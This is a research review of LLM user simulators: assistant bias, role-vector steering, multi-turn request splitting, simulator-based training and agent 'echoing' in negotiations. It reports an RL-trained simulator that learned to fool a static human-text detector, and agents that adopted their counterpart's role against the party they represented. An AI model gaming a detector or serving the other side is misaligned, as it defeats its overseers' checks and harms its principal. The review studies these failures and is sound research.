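| Simulator | Details conveyed | Ended | Passed as human | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 76.9% | 48.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | 85.1% | 21.8% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6, prompted | 86.1% | 63.5% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
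| GPT-5.6-Luna, prompted | 85.8% | 45.5% | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 49.8% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 37.5% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 82.8% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 80.2% |

GPT-5.6-Sol, which Gul and colleagues describe as a strong assistant, was the best of the prompted simulators, so the ranking doesn't support the idea that better assistants are worse at simulating users. But newer models weren't consistently better at it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, did no better overall than the much older and smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

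Newer assistants seem to have overcome some of the cruder failures. GPT-5.6-Sol ended about half of its conversations, and over 99% of them were free of copying and role-switching. These figures can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's, because Gul and colleagues counted endings anywhere in the conversation and didn't try to make the simulator leave its role.

The remaining problem is largely style and pace. Real users revealed 56% of their request in the first message, while GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two prompted assistants examined for this, revealed 70% to 77%. Real users also used a median of 34 words per detail, compared with 83 for GPT-5.6-Sol. GPT-5.6-Sol's conversations were valid 35% of the time when the request had one detail, but almost never when it had six or seven.

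UserLM-8b has the opposite weakness. It often sounds human but drifts off topic or ends the conversation before stating its full request. The original six tests missed this because they measured only whether the model avoided copying the wording of the intent and resisted distraction, and a simulator can do both without stating its full request.

### Starting from a base model or from an assistant

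To test the effect of assistant tuning, Naous and colleagues trained the base and assistant versions of the same Llama models on the same user turns. This is a better experiment than comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini, which can't isolate that effect because the two models differ in many ways.

| Test | 1B, from assistant | 1B, from base | 8B, from assistant | 8B, from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
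| Variety | 89.0 | 90.9 | 89.0 | 94.6 |
| Overlap with intent (lower is better) | 8.4 | 3.1 | 8.9 | 2.7 |
| Ending (F1) | 45.2 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 63.5 |
| Looks human | 53.8 | 79.0 | 56.5 | 80.2 |
| Keeps user role | 91.1 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Keeps to goal | 98.0 | 93.6 | 97.8 | 94.7 |

Even after training on a million examples of user text, models that started as assistants looked less human than their counterparts without assistant tuning. They also copied more from the intent and were worse at ending conversations. Since the models in each pair differ only in their earlier tuning, this is the most direct evidence that assistant tuning causes part of the bias.

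However, starting from an assistant made almost no difference to how well the model stayed in the user's role, and slightly improved how well it kept to the goal, perhaps because it had already learned to follow instructions. GPT-4o's failure in the role test may therefore be fairly easy to train away, while an assistant's way of writing is harder to remove. The experiment covers two small models from one family, and a base model's advantage could shrink with more training.

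UserLM-2.0, Gul and colleagues' successor to UserLM-8b, shows that a tuned assistant can still become a good simulator. They started from the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B. After SFT on user turns, 27.8% of its conversations were valid, already twice UserLM-8b's 13.0%. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because they also changed the training data, using a larger release of WildChat and leaving out conversations with only one user message.

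They then applied reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + ending)

Quality is 1 if the conversation has none of the gross faults and 0 otherwise, so a single gross fault cancels the rest of the score. Coverage is the share of details conveyed, and naturalness is 1 if a detector classifies the messages as human-written. The last term adds 0.2 if the conversation ends after all the details have been conveyed and subtracts 0.2 if it ends before then. A natural conversation without gross faults that covers 80% of the details and then stops would score 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6.

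The detector needed regular retraining. Against a detector that was never retrained, the simulator learned within 75 steps to fool it by writing fewer, longer messages, and only 11.3% of its conversations later passed as human. The pass rate was 42.0% with no naturalness reward and 71.8% with a detector retrained every 25 steps. Rewards from an LLM judge also worked poorly, giving pass rates of 14.0% and 24.5% in two versions.

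Even so, UserLM-2.0 is easy to recognise. Gul and colleagues trained one detector specifically on each simulator's conversations, and it gave UserLM-2.0 an average probability of being human of 9.4%, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning. The higher overall pass rate is possible because a conversation has to fool only one of the three detectors.

### Finding a direction for the user's role

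The experiments with different starting points show that earlier tuning matters, but not how it affects the model's internal processing. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines this processing in Qwen 3.5 9B, a tuned assistant. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. An activation direction is a direction in the space of possible activations that corresponds to a trait or role.

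To find one for the user's role, Jeong and colleagues sampled 720 real conversations, 30 for each of 24 topics. The model wrote two reflections on each conversation, one from the user's point of view and one from the assistant's. GPT-5 Mini filtered out reflections that didn't fit the assigned role. The researchers then took the activations at the first token of each reflection and calculated a difference of means:

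v = (1/N) · Σᵢ ( hᵢ(user) − hᵢ(assistant) )

Here N is the number of conversations, and hᵢ(user) and hᵢ(assistant) are the activations for the two reflections on conversation i. Both reflections are about the same conversation, so most topic-related activation should cancel out.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same with two. Suppose the user reflections on two conversations give (5, 6) and (7, 7), and the assistant reflections give (3, 1) and (3, 4). The differences are (2, 5) and (4, 3), and their average, v, is (3, 4).

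Steering means adding this direction to the model's activations while it writes:

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for length, and α sets the strength of the steering. In the example, v has length 5, so v/‖v‖ is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the current activation h is (6, −8), which has length 10. Steering with α = 0.2 then adds a step of length 2, which is (1.2, 1.6), and the result is (7.2, −6.4). A negative α pushes the model towards the assistant's role.

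### What steering changes

Jeong and colleagues first had the model write requests for 100 everyday goals, without telling it to sound like a user. GPT-5 Mini scored the requests from 1 to 5 on how short, informal and sparing with information they were. Steering at layer 11 with α = 0.3 raised the average from 1.51 to 3.76, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 1.05. For a goal about flat-pack furniture, the unsteered model wrote a request for help with reviewing the manual, organising the tools and securing every part, while the steered model wrote a greeting and two plain sentences.

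Thirty people rated 200 of these requests, and their ratings showed the same trend, rising from 2.23 without steering to 3.77 with the strongest steering. But some of the improvement came from copying. As α rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the share of the request's wording that matched the goal, in order, rose from about 30% to 63%. Under the measure Naous and colleagues used, repeating the stated goal is a sign of a poor simulator.

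In the second experiment, the model read 735 WildChat conversations and predicted after each exchange whether the user would continue or leave. It predicted that the user would leave in 48% of cases without steering and in 67% with steering at α = 0.3. Jeong and colleagues interpret the rise as a stronger tendency to disengage when an assistant makes mistakes.

The details don't fit that reading well. All the users in the sample stayed for eight exchanges, and the model predicted the correct exchange in at most 6% of cases, so nearly all of its predicted departures came too early. Steering also increased predicted departures more in conversations that ended because the task was done (from 27% to 56%) than in those that ended after a failure by the assistant (from 52% to 69%). It seems to have made the model more likely to predict departures in general.

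Strong steering also led to caricature. In a third experiment, Jeong and colleagues had the model play a confused student talking to a mathematics tutor and compared its messages with those of real students.

| Share of messages with | Real students | No steering | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 40.5% | 45.7% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 7.5% | 18.9% |
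| Mistakes | 9.7% | 12.7% | 14.8% | 16.8% | 24.7% |
| Clarifying questions | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.6% | 77.3% | 73.2% |

With α = 0.3, the model misunderstood about as often as real students, but it made more than twice as many mistakes as they did and expressed far too much doubt. It asked too many questions at every strength. Overall similarity to the real students, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose only from 2.61 to 2.73, and all the gain came from writing style. Prompting raised similarity much more, to 3.50, when it had the model reason first and included a profile of the particular student and the length of that student's messages. Steering on top of a profile usually made the results worse, because it pushed every simulated student towards the same generic user.

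### Cause and correlation

Steering changes the activations directly, and reversing it has the opposite effect on style. This is good evidence that the direction influences how user-like the model's messages are. Granite 3.3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar effects on style, though both sometimes produced gibberish at α = 0.3.

The finding is weaker evidence about where assistant bias comes from. Jeong and colleagues extracted the direction from tuned assistants, so they can't tell whether post-training created the contrast between the roles or the base model already had it. Finding the same direction in a base model and tracking it through post-training would help. They also compared the direction with those for 20 assistant traits, using a method from work on the Assistant Axis, a direction for an assistant's default character. Most of the traits, including cooperativeness, pointed modestly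 away from the user's role. Patience pointed slightly towards it, which is odd if the direction represents the impatience that simulators lack.

In unsteered conversations, the link with realism is only a correlation. Across 3,150 tutoring conversations, simulators with higher activation along the user direction were more similar to the real students (r = 0.43). The correlation was 0.52 for writing style but only 0.20 for how the student worked through the problem, or about 4% of the variation. The conversations came from seven prompts, and a detailed prompt could affect activation and realism separately.

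In another set of conversations, activation along the user direction fell as the exchange went on, with each of the four prompts given to the simulator. This is consistent with the model gradually slipping out of the user's role. But detailed instructions about the user's writing style also lowered activation, so low activation doesn't necessarily mean the simulated user is unrealistic.

### Reactions to an unhelpful assistant

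A simulator trained on ordinary conversations may learn how people behave when a conversation goes well but not how they react when it goes badly. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a shopping assistant. The researchers paid 897 people to look for clothes and randomly sent about a fifth of the tasks to a deliberately bad version of the assistant, which misread keywords, dwelt on minor details and searched poorly. After each task, participants rated how they had felt at every turn. Average frustration rose from 0.06 with the good assistant to 0.16 with the bad one, and satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

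The Google researchers built three simulators from Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which mentioned that real users are brief and may leave if annoyed. The second also received the three most similar human conversations as examples at each turn. They tuned the third on the human conversations. In the main test, the examples and the tuning data came only from people who had used the good assistant, and the simulators then talked to the bad one.

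The simulator with only a prompt stayed "unnaturally polite and patient", according to *ConvApparel*, a blog post about the study (Meshi and Goldman, 2026). The other two became more frustrated, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, as the human shoppers had. Still, a detector trained on all three simulators gave their conversations an average probability of 0.004 of being human. Even a program that used only single words and word pairs could tell simulated from human conversations 92% of the time.

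The simulator played an annoyed customer more convincingly when it was given a few real conversations as examples. This is evidence about assistant bias because the examples left the model's weights, and therefore its assistant tuning, unchanged. It agrees with the earlier finding that tuning can skew how a model identifies its task without erasing the skill. However, the examples may have contained some annoyance to copy, since a few people were frustrated even with the good assistant.

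The measure of frustration is also rough. An LLM judge rated the simulators' feelings from the text, and on human conversations its ratings correlated only weakly with the participants' own reports (a rank correlation of about 0.17). Human observers did no better, at 0.12. The judge also exaggerated the difference between the good and bad assistants, so the direction of the simulators' reactions is more trustworthy than their size.

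## Requests that arrive over several turns

Researchers can use simulated users to test how well an assistant does when a request arrives in parts. For example, a user may ask for a database query and mention two messages later that it should cover only one shop. The assistant ends up with the same information as if everything had come in one message, so any difference in its success comes from the form of the conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured that difference for 15 models in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*.

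### One request in five pieces

Laban and colleagues took 600 complete requests from existing tests and split each into pieces, which they call shards. GPT-4o proposed the pieces, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. The first piece gives the general goal, and each later one adds a detail. One of their examples is a maths problem about a boy called Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes. The problem asks how long he needs to have 60. It becomes five pieces:

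1. How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

A user simulator based on GPT-4o-mini has all the pieces of the request and reveals at most one per turn, in its own words. It chooses the piece that best fits the conversation, so if the assistant asks how fast Jay works, the simulator can answer. The assistant gets no warning that more details are coming.

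Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and 8 melt, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours to have 60. An assistant that answers after the fourth piece, before it learns about the melting, will say 3 hours, which is right given the information so far. When the fifth piece arrives, it should start again. If it adjusts its old answer instead, it might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and that replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. This is wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra time. This mistake is hypothetical, but Laban and colleagues found that models often answer too early and then rely too heavily on their earlier answers.

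The conversation ends when the assistant answers correctly or the pieces of the request run out. In a revised version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out that this scoring favours split requests, because the assistant can answer after every piece and only its best answer counts, while it gets one attempt at a complete request.

Splitting a request could also lose information or make the request harder to understand. To check this, the researchers gave the models all the pieces as a list in a single message. The models kept 95.1% of their original performance on average, so rewording the request explains little of the drop.

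### How far scores fell

The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model handled each request ten times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. These are GPT-4o's scores out of 100:

| Task | Complete request | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 88.4 | 82.9 | 61.3 |
| Database queries | 93.6 | 91.7 | 42.3 |
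| Commands for other software | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 |
| Maths problems | 93.8 | 91.9 | 67.9 |
| Captions for tables | 42.1 | 32.2 | 20.5 |
| Summaries of documents | 23.9 | 23.9 | 10.6 |

Every model did worse on every task when the request was split. Scores were on average 39% lower than for the complete request, with drops ranging from about 34% for Llama 4 Scout to 50% for OLMo-2-13B. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%. Their replies were about a third longer than those of the other models, and the researchers found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions about what the user wants.

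All the tasks are in English and have answers that a program or an LLM judge can score. The experiment doesn't show whether the same thing happens in creative writing.

### Lost ability and lost consistency

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer solve some requests, or that it solves them less consistently. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues looked at the ten scores for each request and defined

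aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is close to a model's best result, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. When requests were split across several turns, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. The researchers conclude that the models mostly lost consistency.

These measures separate aptitude from reliability less cleanly than they seem to. In four of the six tasks, each answer is either right and scores 100 or wrong and scores 0. If a model solves a request in two to eight of its ten runs, its aptitude and unreliability are both 100, so a fall from eight successes to two would change neither figure. High aptitude on these tasks therefore means only that the model can still solve most requests occasionally, and a split conversation makes this more likely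 by giving the model extra attempts.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the earlier conversation itself lowers performance. If the assistant still had no correct answer after the last piece, the simulator told it that its answers were wrong and repeated all the pieces in one message. This raised GPT-4o's score across the four right-or-wrong tasks from 59.1 to 76.6. But GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation, 14 points more than when the list followed a conversation that contained its own mistakes.

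Other remedies helped less. When the simulator repeated all the earlier pieces at every turn, GPT-4o scored 65.3. A system prompt warning that the request might be incomplete improved performance by about 1%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely token each time, left unreliability at around 30 points.

Real users tend to put more into their first message than this simulator does, so Laban and colleagues also divided 31 requests into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with the complete request, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. They conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there are at least two. This fits GPT-4o-mini better than GPT-4o, since GPT-4o-mini's unreliability varied between 45 and 65 points with no clear trend. All 31 requests were also unusually complex, since most requests in the main experiment divide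 into only three to five pieces.

### Newer models

The gap had narrowed slightly by early 2026. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests with models from GPT-5 onward and found that accuracy fell by 33%, compared with 39% in the earlier tests. The improvement was largest in Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

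Part of the six-point improvement may come from a change in the comparison. The original 39% loss is relative to giving the complete request, whereas The Decoder describes the new loss for split requests as relative to giving all the pieces at once. By that second measure, the original loss would have been about 36%.

Models also have room to improve on a different test of long conversations, where Scale Labs reports that Gemini 3 Pro led with 65.67 and Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking scored 58.97. But these scores don't compare performance on the same request given in one message and over several, so they can't show how much that difference matters.

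### Training a model to wait

The strongest evidence that models keep the ability to solve split requests comes from training. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in two stages, using the models' own answers to requests stated in full.

First, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to hold back its answer or ask for a missing detail until it has every part of the request. For the last turn, the training example is a correct answer that the same model wrote when it received the whole request at once. After this stage alone, the models tended to hold back too often.

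In the second stage, the model goes through a split conversation and writes its own replies along the way. At the final answer, training compares two sets of probabilities for each next token. One set, p, comes from the original model when it sees all the pieces in one message. The other, q, comes from the model in training after the conversation. The loss is the average over the answer's tokens of

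½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(q ‖ m), with m = ½(p + q)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the snowball problem, suppose that the original model gives the digit 5 a probability of 0.9 when it sees everything at once, but the model in training gives it only 0.5 after the conversation. If there is one alternative digit, the loss for that token is about 0.10. It would be zero if the two sets of probabilities were the same.

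On maths problems split over several messages, the trained models scored 92% to 100% as high as the original models did with the whole problem in one message. Training closed 75% to 100% of the gap between the original models' split and single-message scores. For example, a model that scores 90 with a single message, 60 with split messages before training and 87 with split messages afterwards has reached 97% of its single-message score and closed 90% of the gap. Brief further training also recovered most of the loss on database queries and software commands, and the models remained about as good at complete requests.

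No stronger model supplied the final answers, so the assistant must already have had the skill to solve these problems. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to a mismatch between what users express and what models understand, not to a lack of ability. It argues on theoretical grounds that larger models alone won't solve this. It proposes a second model that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions before the assistant receives them.

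However, Chen and colleagues trained and tested their models on conversations with the same structure, in which every missing detail eventually arrives. A model that learns to wait for them will do well in such a test, but the same habit could annoy a real person who considers the request complete and just wants an answer.

### GPT-4o with a different simulated user

Laban and colleagues used a simulated user that is cooperative and never changes its mind, and they suspect that real people would cause larger losses. Naous and colleagues, a team that includes Laban, tested this with UserLM-8b, the model they had trained on real users' messages.

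The researchers ran ten conversations with each simulator for each of 65 maths and Python requests from the same collection, always using GPT-4o as the assistant. It solved 74.6% of tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, 73.2% when GPT-4o-mini did, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers conclude that tests with realistic users expose weaknesses that tests with cooperative simulators miss.

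The drop could also occur because UserLM-8b, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, explains the task less well. The paper's detailed figures help distinguish between the two possible causes.

| | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b as user |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that repeat a required piece | 9.4% | 54.3% |
| Conversations that add a new demand | 1.1% | 43.8% |
| Maths: pieces conveyed | 97.1% | 76.5% |
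| Maths: tasks solved | 85% | 46% |
| Python: pieces conveyed | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Python: tasks solved | 70% | 63% |

Every piece of a maths problem was needed to solve it, yet UserLM-8b left out nearly a quarter of the pieces. If each incomplete conversation lacked half of its pieces, for example, about 47% of conversations would be incomplete. The assistant could then solve at most 53% of the problems without guessing, and it solved 46%. Missing information could therefore explain most of the drop in maths. Judging by the overall averages, about 20 of the 65 requests were maths problems, and these account for roughly 12 of the 17 points that GPT-4o lost.

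Real users seem to leave out less than this. In Gul and colleagues' comparison, which used different requests, they conveyed nearly all of the details, so GPT-4o's 97% in maths is closer to human behaviour on this point.

The Python results are better evidence for the researchers' interpretation, because the two simulators conveyed nearly the same share of the pieces. The assistant's success rate was still 7 points lower with UserLM-8b. But in 45.5% of these conversations, UserLM-8b added demands, such as a particular function name or a ban on Python's built-in min and max functions. Real users also change and extend their requests, but a requirement added by the simulator can make the original task harder.

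Naous and colleagues limited UserLM-8b's messages to 25 words, which kept it from revealing the whole problem at once. But real users do sometimes put the whole problem in one message, and the limit excluded those easier conversations. It would be fairer to compare only the conversations in which both simulators gave the assistant all the necessary information, and better still to have people attempt the same 65 tasks. Without either comparison, the 17-point drop shows that an assistant's score depends heavily on which simulator plays the user, but it doesn't show that 57.4% is closer to what people would experience.

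### Training assistants with simulated users

Developers can also use simulated users to train assistants, which gives another way to judge a simulator. If it behaves enough like a person, an assistant trained with it should work better with people. Suh, Raj and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*.

They compared four simulators, all built from the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

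- a basic role-player, which had a goal and instructions to act as a user;
- a role-player whose conversations opened with a real user's message from WildChat;
- a role-player with a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user;
- a simulator fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, much like UserLM.

The assistant was a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Four copies of it each trained with a different simulator, using the reinforcement learning method GRPO. A conversation could have up to five user messages. Two LLM judges, who were shown the user's goal, then each scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and the average was the reward. The assistant never saw the goal, so it had to infer from the conversation what the user wanted.

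Only the simulator varied, so differences between the trained assistants should come from the simulators or from chance differences between training runs.

### What people preferred

For the human evaluation, 283 people recruited online wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with an assistant's help. Each person saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from it for at least five turns. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

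Participants preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%). They preferred it to the assistant trained with the basic role-player 57.3% of the time (53.4% to 61.1%). Training with the basic role-player brought no detectable improvement, as participants preferred that assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time (46.5% to 54.9%).

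Participants often described the best assistant as personal and attentive to context, though some found its replies too long or too literary when they wanted something brief. A 58% win rate is a modest gain. The study also doesn't show whether people would notice a difference between the fine-tuned simulator's assistant and those trained with the two improved role-players, because the only role-player it included was the basic one.

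The researchers compared all the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations kept out of the public WildChat data. Each assistant wrote the next reply, and three LLM judges graded it against a checklist made for that conversation. The table also shows the judges' scores, rescaled to 100, for each assistant's conversations with two of the simulators.

| Assistant trained with | Score with basic role-player | Score with fine-tuned simulator | WildBench wins against untrained | People's preference over untrained |
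|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 68.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Basic role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player, real first message | 87.6 | 78.2 | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-player, persona | 87.6 | 80.3 | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also beat the one trained with the persona role-player on WildBench, winning 58.5% of comparisons. WildBench may favour the first assistant because its tasks come from the same website as the users the simulator learned from. In the human study, which avoids this problem, the advantage over the untrained assistant was smaller.

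Larger simulators produced better assistants only when the simulators were fine-tuned, and almost all of that gain came from the step from 14 to 32 billion parameters. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the untrained assistant 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time, respectively.

The benefits were greatest in open-ended work. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist items in creative writing, and 10.2 more in editing, than the one trained with the basic role-player. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding, two of the areas where Laban and colleagues found large losses. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those areas depends more on solving the problem than on interacting with the user. Training with realistic simulated users may therefore make an assistant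 more pleasant to write with but no less likely to get lost when a maths problem is split over several turns, though Suh and colleagues did not test this directly.

### How far to trust a simulated score

In tests with the basic role-playing simulator, the assistant trained with that simulator improved from 68.5 to 88.5 points and looked as good as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Human participants, however, saw no improvement in the first assistant and preferred the second. The first had apparently learned behaviour that worked with its training simulator but not with people. A developer who tested only with the basic simulator would have wrongly concluded that the two assistants were equally good.

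Testing with the fine-tuned simulator ranked the assistants in the same order as WildBench. To check that an assistant wasn't again scoring well just because it was tested with the simulator it had trained with, the researchers fine-tuned another simulator on later WildChat conversations and used it only for testing. The assistant trained with the original fine-tuned simulator still scored highest, at 82.8, and the next best scored 76.8. Developers can therefore catch some false gains by testing with a simulator that wasn't used in training. However, all of these assistants came from one small model, and people tested only three of them.

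Dou and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *SimulatorArena*, a collection of 909 annotated conversations in which assistants tutored people in mathematics or helped them write documents. They checked whether simulated users rated assistants as people had. The best simulators, which used profiles of users' backgrounds and writing styles, reached a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings on both tasks, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. At 0.7, a simulator can usually tell a good assistant from a poor one, but it may well reverse the order of two that are close in quality.

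A simulator can also rank assistants correctly but score them inaccurately, for example by giving every assistant 20 points too many. Laban and colleagues' comparison partly avoids this problem because it concerns the difference between two ways of delivering the same request. A simulator that reveals details unnaturally slowly could still exaggerate that difference, and one that never loses patience, like the prompted shopper in *ConvApparel*, could hide part of it.

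## Conversations with another assistant or with several people

If an assistant playing the user in a test slips out of the role, it only spoils the test. A slip can do more harm when two models deal with each other on behalf of real people, with no person taking part who could notice it. Google, IBM and Cisco are developing protocols for such exchanges, in which one company's assistant might book a hotel room from another's. Group chats are also unusual, because the assistant has to work out which of several people is speaking and whether to reply.

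### Buyers that start to sell

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, studied conversations between agents, which are models given a role, a goal and some tools. They call it "echoing" when an agent abandons its own role and adopts its partner's. They paired each of 22 customer agents with each of three seller agents, for 66 configurations, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately. The agents played out hotel bookings, car purchases, industrial supply orders and patients' consultations with doctors. They ran more than 2,500 conversations, or about 38 per configuration across the four domains.

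Each agent had private instructions and a private scoring rule, and the two exchanged only messages. In the published hotel prompt, the customer's agent wants a king bed for at most $150 a night. It gains a point for every dollar below that limit and loses one for every dollar above it. Wi-Fi is worth 5 points, and breakfast and late checkout are worth 3 each. The hotel's agent gains 10 points for a completed booking and a tenth of a point for every dollar of profit.

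In one of the published conversations, GPT-5 plays the hotel and Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the customer. Towards the end, the hotel offers a king room with Wi-Fi, breakfast and late checkout for $145, and says it can go down to $140 if the customer confirms immediately. The customer accepts $140 and gives its name as John Smith. The hotel confirms the reservation. The customer then replies as if it were the hotel. It tells "Mr. Smith" that his room is confirmed, says it looks forward to welcoming him to the Business Center Hotel, and asks if it can help with anything else.

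This slip cost the customer nothing, because the agents had already agreed on a price. Under the published scoring rule, the deal was worth 10 + 5 + 3 + 3 = 21 points. In another conversation, a buyer running on OpenAI's o3 failed completely at its task of ordering battery cells. When the seller couldn't find them in its catalogue, the buyer wrote a formal sales offer for 100,000 cells at $3.20 each. In a third, a car dealer asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer echoed the dealer's role, replying that it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer agreed, which saved the customer $1,000.

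Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that echoing leads to worse deals for one of the parties, but they don't compare the value of deals with and without it. About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed transaction, so a developer who checked only for completion would miss the problem.

### How the judge detects echoing

GPT-4o labelled each completed conversation for whether an agent had adopted its partner's role, which one, and in which message this first happened. The instructions given to GPT-4o for hotel conversations describe both roles and list warning signs, such as a customer announcing that a booking is confirmed or welcoming a guest.

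To check the judge, AI researchers labelled 150 conversations without seeing its verdicts, choosing roughly equal numbers that it had and hadn't flagged. They agreed with it 91.1% of the time. According to the published figures, about 13% of the flagged conversations were false alarms, and the judge missed echoing in about 4% of the others. These errors almost cancel out. If the judge flags 28% of conversations, the corrected rate is about

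0.28 × 0.87 + 0.72 × 0.04 = 27%

Other judges gave much higher rates, though. On the same sample of conversations, GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0%, an OpenAI model listed as GPT-120B in 38.3%, Claude Haiku in 40.9% and GPT-4.1 in 46.2%. The human labels support GPT-4o's stricter judgments, but the reviewers used the same written criteria as the judge. Differences between the tested models are therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

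### Rates by model and domain

| Model | Buying and selling | Medical consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the domain | 15–18% (range for Gemini 2.5 models) |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supplies | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | none |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average | none |

Echoing rates varied even more between domains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 than for GPT-4o, with gaps of about 43 percentage points. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that a doctor's clear authority over a patient protects against echoing. That may be true for most of these models, but Llama 3.1 8B echoed almost three times as often in the medical conversations as in the commercial ones.

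Reasoning before each reply reduced echoing only slightly, from 37.7% of conversations without reasoning to 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9% with low, medium and high reasoning effort. The published reasoning texts rarely mention the assigned role. In one, a customer agent decides to keep its goodbye polite because "the user" wouldn't care about its score. The model seems to have treated the hotel as someone it was serving. Shekkizhar and colleagues caution that such texts often appear to justify a decision after the fact, so they are weak evidence of why a model echoed.

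### Late slips and possible remedies

On average, echoing began at turn 7.6, and conversations that contained it lasted 9.6 turns, compared with 8.7 for the rest. The researchers attribute the late start to the growing length of the conversation, which may weaken the influence of the original instructions. But many cases may come late because agents confirm bookings and welcome guests only after they reach a deal. Varying how long the agents negotiate before agreeing could separate the two explanations. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 began echoing earlier, around the third or fourth turn, but these averages cover few cases because both models rarely echoed.

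Shekkizhar and colleagues tried three remedies.

- **Clearer instructions.** One version of the prompt told the customer that it represented only the customer's interests and wasn't responsible for the hotel's success. This helped some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in well over half of its conversations.
- **Reminders.** Every few turns, the software added the agent's role to one of its earlier messages. The agents began to copy the reminders into their replies, and the confusion often got worse.
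- **A declared role.** Each reply had to fill in two fields, one for the agent's role and one for its message, and only the message went to the partner. Echoing fell to 9% in tests with GPT and Claude Sonnet models.

Declaring the role was the most effective remedy, but the 9% can't be compared directly with the average for all models because it excludes the Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest rate of all. The researchers left these models out because they didn't reliably support tools and structured replies together.

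### Is assistant tuning to blame for echoing?

Shekkizhar and colleagues think a model may fall back on the familiar role of serving customers when it has to buy something, because in training it usually serves customers and rarely is one. This would resemble the way prompted user simulators return to the assistant's role. The researchers' main evidence is that customers echoed more than sellers. But they tested 22 customer agents and only three sellers, and they chose the sellers partly because those models rarely echoed. A fairer test would have each pair of models swap roles.

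The low rates for Llama show that echoing doesn't depend only on size, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect differences in post-training. But models from different companies also differ in their base models and pre-training data. Naous and colleagues could trace part of assistant bias to tuning because they trained base and assistant versions of the same models on the same user messages. Shekkizhar and colleagues made no such comparison, so assistant tuning remains a plausible but untested cause of echoing.

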